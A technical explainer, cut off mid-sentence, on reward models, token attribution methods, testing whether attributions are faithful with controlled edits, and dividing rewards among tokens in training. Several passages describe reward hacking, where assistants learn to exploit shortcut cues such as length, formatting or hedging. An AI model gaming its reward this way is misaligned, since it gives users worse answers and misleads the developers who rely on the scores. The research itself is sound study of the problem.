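# Testing reward model attributions against controlled counterfactual edits

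## Reward models, attributions and the idea of testing one with an edit

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for the quality of the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses so that the preferred one scores higher, and then use its scores to train the language models behind chat assistants. The score comes with no explanation, so attribution methods try to explain it by estimating how much each word of the response raised or lowered it. Those estimates may be wrong, and one way to check them is to rewrite the words in question and score the response again.

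### How a reward model turns text into a score

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long vector of numbers for each token, its hidden state. A final layer normally converts that vector into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a "scalar head", a small linear layer with a single output. The usual recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, is to feed in the prompt and response together, take the hidden state at the last real token and pass it through the head. *CRISP* (2026) gives the formula for two such models, both built on Qwen3 language models:

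$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ is the last hidden state, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned. The score has no upper or lower bound. Every earlier token can influence the last hidden state, so every word can change the score, but the score doesn't show how much each word contributed.

The training data are pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a rater chose. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives, for a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$,

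$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The quantity $m$ is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 1 a 73% chance that the rater picks $y^+$, and a margin of 3 a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

over all the pairs. A pair at margin 3 adds about 0.05 to this loss, and a pair at margin −3 adds about 3.05, so most of the pressure comes from pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses will bring the loss down, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

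### Why a raw score has no zero

The loss depends on the two scores only through their difference. Add the same amount $C(x)$ to every response to a given prompt, and it cancels:

$$[r(x,y^+)+C(x)] - [r(x,y^-)+C(x)] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that preference data leave a reward model underdetermined, since $C(x)$ can take any value and can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by such a term lead to the same optimal language model under the standard training objective. A model that scores two answers at 2.1 and 0.4 is therefore interchangeable with one that scores them at 102.1 and 100.4, so a score of zero doesn't mean an answer is neutral and a positive score doesn't mean it is acceptable.

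Developers often fix a zero point anyway. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take medians and minimums across several reward models, which makes no sense if each model has its own prompt-dependent offset $C(x)$, so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in a pair. *ToolRM* (2025), on reward models for software tool calls, uses the same penalty. It pushes the two scores toward a sum of zero, but that zero is a convention. For this reason, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, still interpret their reward scores only relative to one another.

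Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "factually wrong", are an exception because they have a fixed zero, as Eisenstein and colleagues note. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also argues that the theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. With enough of these comparisons, the separate constants would be replaced by one shared constant, which could still take any value.

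Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that standard explanation techniques usually require an output that is meaningful on its own, whereas a reward has meaning only in a comparison. Suppose an edit halves a response's score, from 2.1 to 1.05. In the shifted model, where every score is 100 higher, the same edit takes the score from 102.1 to 101.05, a loss of about 1%. Only the drop of 1.05 is the same in both models. Tests should therefore use margins or score changes between versions of a response to one unchanged prompt. These differences can be interpreted under the Bradley-Terry model, where a one-unit drop in a response's score cuts its odds of beating a fixed rival to about 37% of what they were.

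### What the scores steer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Lambert treats this kind of training as one of three parts of current post-training, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Checking by program, as with a maths answer or a test suite for code, is cheaper and harder to exploit, so *What Broke & Why* (2026) reserves learned reward models for tasks that a program can't check, such as open-ended helpfulness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer method for these tasks, in which a language model grades the response against a written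 list of criteria. Learned reward models are therefore used mostly where it is hard to check whether the score was right.

If a feature raises a reward model's score without making the answer better, training tends to make the language model produce more of it, a failure known as reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisers became too brief when tuned for factual accuracy and too wordy when tuned for summary quality, and that assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Combining five reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because all five shared some errors.

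A shortcut cue is a surface feature that a reward model uses in place of the quality it was meant to judge. Length is the best-known example. If raters tended to choose the longer of two answers because it contained more information, a reward model can lower its loss by favouring long answers, even padded ones. Hedging is another candidate. If raters leaned towards the more assertive of two equally correct answers, the model may give lower scores to answers containing "I think" or "it may be", even where doubt is warranted. Formatting (bullets, headings and bold type) can also be a shortcut cue.

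None of these features is a fault in itself. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, and a numbered list is often the better way to give instructions. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on such cues, treats a long or well-formatted preferred answer as harmless if the model still scores it higher after an edit neutralises its length or formatting. Whether a feature is a shortcut cue therefore depends on how the model's score changes under such an edit, which can't be determined by counting bullets in the training data.

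### What an attribution asserts

An attribution is a number assigned to each token or span (a run of neighbouring tokens treated as one unit), meant to say how much it raised or lowered the score. Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response "**Canberra**, I think." With invented numbers, an attribution might look like this:

| Part of the response | bold marks | Canberra | , | I | think | . |
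|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +0.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the name of the city contributed most of the score, the bold type added a little more, and the hedge "I think" lowered it by 0.7. Colouring the text by them produces a heat map. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's attribution as the amount by which the score falls when a padding token, a filler with almost no content, replaces it. A negative value means that the score would rise. Other methods define the numbers differently.

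People use such numbers in two ways. One is auditing, where a large positive number on a bullet marker would be a warning. Audits also draw on other evidence. For instance, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) has reward models score single tokens as complete answers to a prompt about the "greatest thing ever". It finds that scores rise with the emotional positivity of the word, and that in eight of ten models they rise more steeply among positive words than among negative ones.

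The other use of attributions is in training. Wu and colleagues work with a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, and add a bonus to the step's reward for the tokens with the largest attributions. At their default setting, a token with a tenth of the step's total influence receives 5% extra. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a judge, a language model that writes out a verdict. The method attributes the verdict to the tokens of the response and splits the reward among them accordingly.

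A 7-billion-parameter maths model improved from 28.8% to 40.3% on the AIME 2024 competition problems when Wu and colleagues added their token rewards to a reward for correct final answers. This gain is weak evidence about the attributions because the comparison adds both the process reward model and the division of its reward over tokens. Wu and colleagues keep the undivided step reward as a floor because attribution scores can be noisy. They also found that using only the size of an attribution worked better than also using its sign, which takes reward away from tokens that lowered the score.

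### Faithfulness and plausibility

The Canberra table looks sensible, but that is weak evidence that it describes the model correctly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the model's output depends on. People can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but to judge faithfulness that way they would already have to know what the model relied on, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

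An attribution can also help users without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users who trust the nicer-looking heat maps would make better decisions with this system, even though none of the heat maps would show how the model reached its output.

Something similar has happened with real methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps that explain image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the top, which destroys what the network had learned. The maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, but those from another popular method, guided backpropagation, barely did. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds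 of randomisation, although the signed values had lost almost all correlation with the originals. Even an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures.

Edges in images have no direct counterpart in text, so these verdicts on particular methods do not carry over to reward models, though the warning about judging by eye does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, so passing one does not show much.

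A plausible heat map of a reward model's attributions is likely to mislead an auditor most when the model relies on a shortcut cue, because the model is then departing from what a good grader would do. Readers expect a good grader to give weight to "Canberra", so a map that highlights "Canberra" feels right, but an odd map may be the faithful one. Heavy weight on a final full stop, for example, looks like a glitch, yet the full stop may really matter because the model computes its score at the end of the text.

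Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They want researchers to assess how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

### The test

An edit can test a heat map's predictions. If an attribution marks a span as raising the score, then rewriting the span to remove the feature but keep the meaning should lower the score. The same kind of rewrite should raise the score if the attribution marks the span as lowering it. In the example, removing the bold type should lower the response's score, and removing "I think" should raise it.

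*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic in both directions, to explanations written as sentences rather than as token scores. If an explanation names a behaviour that the reward model favours, then, with everything else held as constant as possible, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score.

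The test is inherently limited because no rewrite can remove "Canberra" from the answer and keep the meaning. Replacing it with "Sydney" would probably lower the score, but that would show only that the model can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Edits that preserve meaning are therefore best for checking claims about surface features, where shortcut cues occur.

The measurement itself is simple. Call the edited response $y'$ and keep the rival response $y^-$ fixed. The change in margin is

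$$[r(x,y) - r(x,y^-)] - [r(x,y') - r(x,y^-)] = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

so the rival drops out, and the change in margin equals the change in score. Liu and colleagues take the absolute value of this quantity, which suits their purpose of finding preferences that wobble under surface edits. Testing an attribution requires the sign as well, because the attribution predicted a direction.

A cruder measure is the preference flip, a change in which of the two responses scores higher. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the prompt asks for advice about school exams. Making the better answer vague lowered its reward but left it ahead of the other, whereas making it encourage cheating put it behind. Whether a flip occurs depends on the starting margin as much as on the edit. If an edit lowers the better answer's reward by 0.4, the preference flips when the two scores started 0.3 apart but not when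 they started 3 apart. A test that counts only flips will therefore miss many real effects on pairs with a large starting margin.

Even when the score moves as predicted, two complications remain. Almost any rewording shifts a reward a little, so the drop has to exceed what a neutral paraphrase would cause. The attribution and the edit also involve slightly different changes to the response. In the definition Wu and colleagues use, a padding token replaces "think", while the edit produces a fluent sentence without the hedge.

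## How a single reward is divided among tokens

Swapping a word for padding, as Wu and colleagues do, is one of several ways to split a score over the words of a response. The methods measure different things, and they can disagree even about a reward model simple enough to write on one line. Suppose a model scores the answer "Probably Canberra, I think." by giving 2 points for the name of the city and taking off 0.6 if the answer contains any hedge, whether one or two. Let $h_1$, $c$ and $h_2$ be 1 when "Probably", "Canberra" and "I think" are present and 0 when they are absent. Then

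$$r = 2c - 0.6\,(h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2)$$

The full answer scores 1.4 and an empty one scores 0. Because of the product $h_1h_2$, the second hedge doesn't lower the score any further. It isn't obvious how to divide the 0.6 penalty between "Probably" and "I think", and the methods do it differently.

### Replacing one token at a time

A real reward model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Write $E = (e_1, \dots, e_n)$ for the embeddings of the response, with the prompt held fixed, and $b$ for the embedding of the baseline, the stand-in token. The attribution of token $i$ is the drop in score when the stand-in takes its place:

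$$a_i = r(E) - r(E_{i \leftarrow b})$$

Replacing the token instead of deleting it keeps every other token in its original position. This method requires one run of the model per token plus one for the original, or 501 runs for a 500-token answer. That is practical for auditing a few hundred responses, but too slow for reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score new responses at every step.

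In the Canberra example, replacing either hedge alone does not change the reward, because the other still triggers the penalty. Each hedge therefore gets an attribution of 0, although together they lower the reward by 0.6.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient gives all the attributions at once. One backward run through the model shows how fast the score changes as each embedding moves a little. Wu and colleagues extrapolate that rate over the whole distance from the token to the baseline, a first-order Taylor expansion:

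$$a_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} r(E)^{\top}(e_i - b)$$

With an all-zero baseline, this becomes gradient times input, $\nabla_{e_i} r(E)^{\top} e_i$. *Grad2Reward* applies this method to a judge's verdict, using the log-probability of the verdict in place of the reward. The attributions sum to roughly the log-probability for the real response minus the log-probability for a response made of zero vectors.

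The estimate goes wrong when the rate isn't constant. Suppose a score rises one for one with some quantity until the quantity reaches 1, then stays flat. If the quantity is 2 in the response, the gradient is 0 and so is the attribution, yet removing the quantity would lower the score by 1. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) use a related gradient score in *GRAIL* to train maths models, and they point out that such scores also miss tokens that matter only in combination with others.

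Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017, which deals with the flat region. The method moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline $B = (b, \dots, b)$ to the real embeddings and averages the gradient along the way:

$$a_i = (e_i - b)^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} r\big(B + \alpha (E - B)\big)\, d\alpha$$

At any point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over tokens, of each gradient times that token's distance from the baseline. Adding up the changes from one end to the other must give the total change, so

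$$\sum_i a_i = r(E) - r(B)$$

This rule is called completeness. In the flat-topped example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the missing point.

For a reward model, the rule works properly only if the prompt stays unchanged, because both scores then belong to the same prompt and the arbitrary offset $C(x)$ cancels. If the auditor blanks out the prompt too, the sum of the attributions also includes the difference between two unrelated offsets. The method also averages over inputs unlike any the model was trained on, since a point halfway between "Canberra" and padding is not the embedding of any word. Software approximates the integral with a sum over many points, each needing its own forward and backward run. Pala and colleagues rule that out during reinforcement learning because it takes too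 much compute.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME needs only scores, not gradients. It hides random subsets of the tokens, scores each damaged response, and fits a linear formula to the results. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, treat LIME and Shapley values as two versions of one regression. With squared errors it reads:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i, \qquad \min_{g} \; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[r(z) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

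Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ stays and 0 if it is hidden, and $r(z)$ is the score of the partly hidden response. The weight $\pi(z)$ sets how much each version counts, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated formulas. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of token $i$. LIME usually gives most weight to versions close to the original.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are tokens or spans, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the set $S$ is present. Let the tokens arrive in a random order, and note how much each one changes the score on arrival. A token's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

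$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

These values always add up to the score with everything present minus the score with nothing present. Two tokens with the same effect in every context get the same value, and a token that never changes the score gets 0. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed in 2017, in the paper that introduced SHAP, that the regression above returns exactly these values if it drops the penalty $\Omega$ and uses the weights

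$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens that stay. The weight is infinite for the full response and for the empty one, which forces the linear formula to match both.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ tokens takes $2^n$ scores, or about a million for 20 tokens. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number in two ways. First, it divides the reward among larger units than tokens, using phrases from a grammatical parse for medium-length responses and whole sentences for long ones. Second, it computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for units that belong to groups. The calculation tries out subsets within a unit's own group but includes or excludes every other group as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of units, so 20 units need on the order of 400.

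### Attention weights and prefix scores

Two cheaper methods read numbers that the reward model produces anyway. At each layer, a language model updates a token's hidden state with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, and those weights are its attention. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights $\alpha_i$ to hand out shares of the score:

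$$a_i = \alpha_i \, r(x,y), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Cao and colleagues object that this method reads only the final layer, although earlier layers have already moved information between tokens. Attention weights are also never negative, so the method can't assign credit to one token and blame to another. They illustrate this with a film review that opens with "disturbing to sit through" and ends with "powerful and moving story", using a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Attention gives much of the credit to the final full stop. Their own method gives +4.0 to "moving" and +2.2 to "powerful", with negative numbers on the complaint. The second map looks more plausible, but that doesn't show it is more faithful to the model. Koo and colleagues found that nearly all their token-reward maps, including those from SHAP and LIME, put weight on the last token. They suspect this happens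 because training acts on the score at that position, so weight there can be faithful.

*RED* (2024) reads the score after every token instead of only at the end, and credits each token with the change:

$$a_i = r(x, y_{\le i}) - r(x, y_{\le i-1})$$

One method credits each token with the change in score when that token is added, so the credits sum to the full score minus the score of the prompt alone. This takes only one forward pass, because the model computes a hidden state at every position and the scalar head can convert each one into a score. But developers normally train that head on complete responses, so its output halfway through a sentence may mean little.

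Applied to the Canberra rule, the methods give these results:

| Method | Probably | Canberra | I think | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one span at a time | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Shapley values | −0.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Prefix scores | −0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 |

LIME gives each hedge −0.3 if it weights all eight versions of the answer equally. The more weight it puts on versions with little hidden, the closer these values are to 0. The table has no row for attention because two networks could both follow the rule, giving the same score for every input, and still have different attention weights.

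Every row is correct under its own definition. An auditor would conclude from the first two rows that the model doesn't penalize hedging, but from the last row that it penalizes "Probably" and not "I think".

### What stands in for a missing token

All these methods except attention compare the response with a version in which a token is absent. "Absent" can be defined in several ways, and the choice can reverse the sign of a token's attribution. For example, if a token's embedding is $e = (1, 1)$ and the gradient is $(2, -1)$, the Taylor attribution is $2 - 1 = +1$ measured from a zero baseline, but $0 - 1 = -1$ measured from a baseline at $(1, 0)$.

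Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters for their method, P2T (process-to-token). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths language model, with token rewards from the process reward model ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, and varied only the baseline. In the last row, every token gets the full reward of its reasoning step.

| Baseline | Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
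| Mean of the vocabulary's embeddings | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| No division within steps | 50.6% |

Dividing the reward brought no improvement when the end-of-turn token was the baseline. Wu and colleagues explain that this token marks a finished response, which is closely related to what the process reward model judges, so inserting it adds a signal instead of removing one. The zero vector and the vocabulary mean carry no such signal, but the model never received either as an input in training. The padding token is at least a real token, and it rarely appears inside a chain of reasoning. The explanation is reasonable, but they don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so a gap of one point could be noise. The 3.5-point gap between the best and worst baselines is harder to dismiss, given that dividing the reward adds only 3.2 points in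 the best case.

Gradient times input is the Taylor formula with the zero vector as the baseline, which ranked third of the four baselines here. *Grad2Reward* uses zero for simplicity and notes that other baselines are possible in principle.

Cao and colleagues face the same choice with Shapley values. They replace a missing span with blank spaces, which assumes that the reward model can score text with gaps, and they set the value of the empty response to 0. This zero makes the Shapley values depend on the reward's offset, which is arbitrary. If 100 is added to every score the model gives, the first span added appears to raise the score by an extra 100, because the empty response stays at 0. Each of $n$ spans comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so every Shapley value grows by $100/n$. In the Canberra example, "I think" goes from −0.3 to +33.0, although the shifted model ranks every pair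 of answers as before. Using the model's score for a blank response as $v(\varnothing)$ would remove the problem. *RED* does the equivalent when it subtracts the score of the prompt alone.

### Token rewards in training

Most evidence about these reward model attributions comes from attempts to train language models with them. When the reward comes only at the end of a response, it is hard for the language model to learn which of several hundred tokens contributed to it, so researchers divide the reward among the tokens.

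Koo and colleagues did this with SHAP and LIME scores from ordinary scalar reward models. They turned the scores into positive shares with a softmax (each share proportional to $e^{\phi_i}$), multiplied each share by the reward, and mixed the result with the undivided reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness dialogues with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. For the win rates below, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning, and the rates are corrected for length.

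| Token reward | Helpfulness: reward score | Helpfulness: win rate | UltraFeedback: reward score | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, score at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned mix | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |

SHAP alone raised the win rate by about 5 points on one dataset and lowered it by about 4 on the other. The tuned mix did best throughout. An automatic search set its proportions by running 25 short training trials and keeping the proportions that scored highest on held-out prompts. Adding attention as a third component worsened results on the helpfulness data, with a reward score of 5.74 and a win rate of 51.0%. Koo and colleagues attribute this to running too few trials for a larger search.

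Because the softmax makes every share positive, a token with a negative attribution still gets a small share of a positive reward. If the reward is negative, the tokens that did most to raise the score get the largest share of the penalty. This was probably rare in these experiments, since average rewards were well above zero, but the sign of a reward depends on an arbitrary offset.

Cao and colleagues report larger gains for SCAR. They compared it with two simple schemes, the whole reward at the end and an equal split over all tokens, and averaged over five training runs:

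| Task | Reward at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Helpful dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

All of these scores come from the reward model used in training, which for the film reviews was the sentiment classifier. Language-model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from end-of-response training in 61.2% of comparisons, and to those from attention credit in 60.3%. For dialogue answers, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%. Computing Shapley values for single tokens was so slow that attention credit produced more reward per GPU hour than SCAR on the summaries, but SCAR produced more when it computed them over phrases.

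P2T works on process reward models, where a positive step reward $R_s$ means that the step looks correct and a negative one that it looks wrong. Each token $i$ of the step receives

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. The signed version replaces the bonus with $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(a_i)\, w_i |R_s|$, so that tokens that lowered the step's score lose reward. These rewards come on top of a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several responses to one prompt, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and pushes every token of a response up or down by the same amount, its advantage.

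P2T's ablations separate the effect of adding a process reward from the effect of dividing it. Training on correct final answers alone gave an average of 48.0%, adding the undivided step reward raised that to 50.6%, and dividing it among tokens raised it to 53.8%. So 3.2 of the 5.8 points came from the division. Changing $\eta$ between 0.25 and 1 moved the result by at most 0.6 points. Changing the process reward model mattered more, and the weakest of three gave 50.0%.

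### Whether better training shows that the attributions are right

These gains may seem to test whether the attributions are faithful. If the scores were meaningless, giving extra reward to the tokens they highlight should have no effect or do harm.

Some evidence supports this. In P2T, equal weights would give each token of a 100-token step a bonus of 0.5%, which is practically the same as not dividing the reward, so the 50.6% run is a control for uninformative weights. The attributions beat that run by 3.2 points. SCAR beat an equal split on all three tasks, by a wide margin on the summaries. The ranking of baselines in P2T also fits the theory, since the baseline that best represents absence produced the best model.

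An equal split is a weak control, however, because it differs from an attribution in two ways. It carries no information about which tokens matter, and it doesn't concentrate the reward on a few of them. A better control shuffles the attribution's weights over the tokens. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, ran this control for their own method, DATC, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a scalar preference reward model. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench test answer quality on general instructions.

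| Training method | Reward score | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% | 7.70 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% | 7.66 |
| *RED* | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% | 6.93 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% | 7.99 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% | 7.51 |

Shuffling the weights among tokens removed DATC's gain, so the gain depends on which token gets which weight. This is the best available evidence that a reward model's gradients contain usable information about individual tokens. But P2T, the method in the table that estimates an attribution in the ordinary sense, performed on par with plain GRPO. Its advantage on maths with process reward models did not carry over to a preference reward model, the kind that an audit for length or hedging would examine.

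DATC succeeds by measuring something else. Part of its calculation is the Taylor formula again, with a new baseline:

$$C_i = \nabla_{e_i} r(E)^{\top}(e_i - \bar{e}_i)$$

where $\bar{e}_i$ is the average embedding of the tokens that the language model might have written at that point, weighted by their probabilities. Further terms turn this into an estimate of how the reward would respond if training made the token more likely. When the language model was all but certain to write a token, $e_i$ and $\bar{e}_i$ nearly coincide, and the estimate is close to 0 however much the reward depends on that token. For training this is sensible, because there was no real alternative to learn about. As an answer to the question of which words produced the score, it would be badly wrong. The weights that train best need not be the most faithful ones.

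The mathematics of reward shaping weakens the inference further. If a scheme splits the reward so that the token rewards of every response add up to the original score, every language model keeps the same expected total, and the best one remains the best. Koo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both prove results of this kind for their methods. The guarantee is useful to a developer, but it also holds for a scheme that puts the entire reward on a randomly chosen token. A split can change the speed and stability of learning, and earlier feedback may help with those even when it goes to the wrong tokens. For this reason, Koo and colleagues didn't expect explanation scores alone to bring large improvements, though they did see a steep fall in the error of the part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward. The guarantee doesn't cover P2T, because its token rewards don't add up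 to a fixed total.

GRAIL shows that token weights can be useful even when they are imprecisely targeted. It uses no reward model and instead weights each token by the magnitude of gradient times embedding, where the gradient comes from the language model's own loss on its final answer. Pala and colleagues found that these weights peak at the beginning and end of the reasoning, regardless of what the tokens there mean. Even so, average accuracy across five models was 3.6 points higher than with GRPO.

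P2T performed worse when it used the signs of its attributions (52.6%) than when it used only their magnitudes (53.8%). If the attributions correctly separated tokens that raised the score from tokens that lowered it, using the signs should have helped. Under the magnitude-only rule, a token that lowered the score of a good step gets a bonus for doing so, which makes it harder to cite P2T's results as support for its attributions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance, so using the signs also changes the total reward. They may be right, in which case the comparison is only weak evidence about the signs themselves.

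Other results suggest that the sign matters. In *Grad2Reward*, gradient times input scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, while the size of the gradient alone scored 38.7 or 38.0, depending on how size was measured. Gradient times input also won on two of the other three benchmarks and roughly tied on the last. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the sign, because the gradient sizes also leave out the embedding. It also makes the gradient sizes look better than they were, because the row labelled as ordinary GRPO repeats the untrained model's scores. The paper's main results give ordinary GRPO 39.5 on HealthBench, which is above both gradient sizes. Hu and colleagues saw a larger effect with DATC. When they kept only the sizes of its two ingredients and dropped the angle between them, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.5%, lower than before reinforcement learning began.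 One possible reason P2T worked without the sign is that every token keeps the undivided step reward.

Training on perfectly faithful attributions could still produce a worse model. If a reward model overrates bullet points, a faithful attribution assigns extra reward to the bullet markers and speeds up reward hacking. A less faithful attribution that missed the bullets might train a better assistant. The trained model's accuracy on maths problems is therefore an especially indirect measure of whether an attribution describes the reward model.

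P2T's Taylor formula approximates the change in score from actually replacing a token. One could test its accuracy directly, with little compute, by replacing the tokens in a few hundred reasoning steps one at a time and comparing the actual changes in score with the estimates. The October 2026 version of the paper does not include this comparison, even in an appendix. It shows that the estimates are useful for training maths models, but not how close they are to the actual changes in score.

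## Why a correct attribution can still mispredict an edit

Replacing tokens one at a time would show how much error the Taylor approximation introduces into P2T's estimates. But an attribution without that error can still mispredict an edit, because each method measures the effect of particular changes to the response, and the edit may be a different change.

### Two hedges and one penalty

A toy reward model subtracts 1 from the score if a response contains any hedges, regardless of how many. The audited response has two, "probably" and "I think". As with the 0.6 penalty in the Canberra example, single-token replacement attributes 0 to each hedge, while Shapley values attribute −0.5 to each.

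An attribution with its sign flipped is a forecast of how removing the span will change the score. Removing a span marked −0.5 should raise the score by 0.5, and removing two such spans should raise it by 1. The last column below is a compromise that gives each hedge −1/3.

| Edit | Actual change | Replacement (0, 0) | Shapley (−0.5, −0.5) | Compromise (−1/3, −1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "probably" | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
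| Remove "I think" | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| Remove both | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.67 |

Replacement correctly predicts the single edits but not the double edit, while Shapley values correctly predict only the double edit. No pair of attributions $a_1$ and $a_2$ can predict all three correctly, because the forecast errors are $-a_1$, $-a_2$ and $-a_1-a_2-1$. The sum of the first two errors minus the third is always 1, so at least one error is a third of a point or more in absolute value.

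Both methods are correct by their own definitions. Even so, the zeros would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises hedging, and the Shapley values a writer who plans to cut one hedge.

Redundancy like this also occurs outside toy models. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which divides credit among cooperating language-model agents instead of words, reports that when every agent has a clone, leaving one out changes nothing, so the leave-one-out scores drop to zero.

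### Every method has its own set of edits

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this dependence on the edit into a formula. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the actual change. For edits that remove a random set $S$ of tokens from a response $y$, it reads

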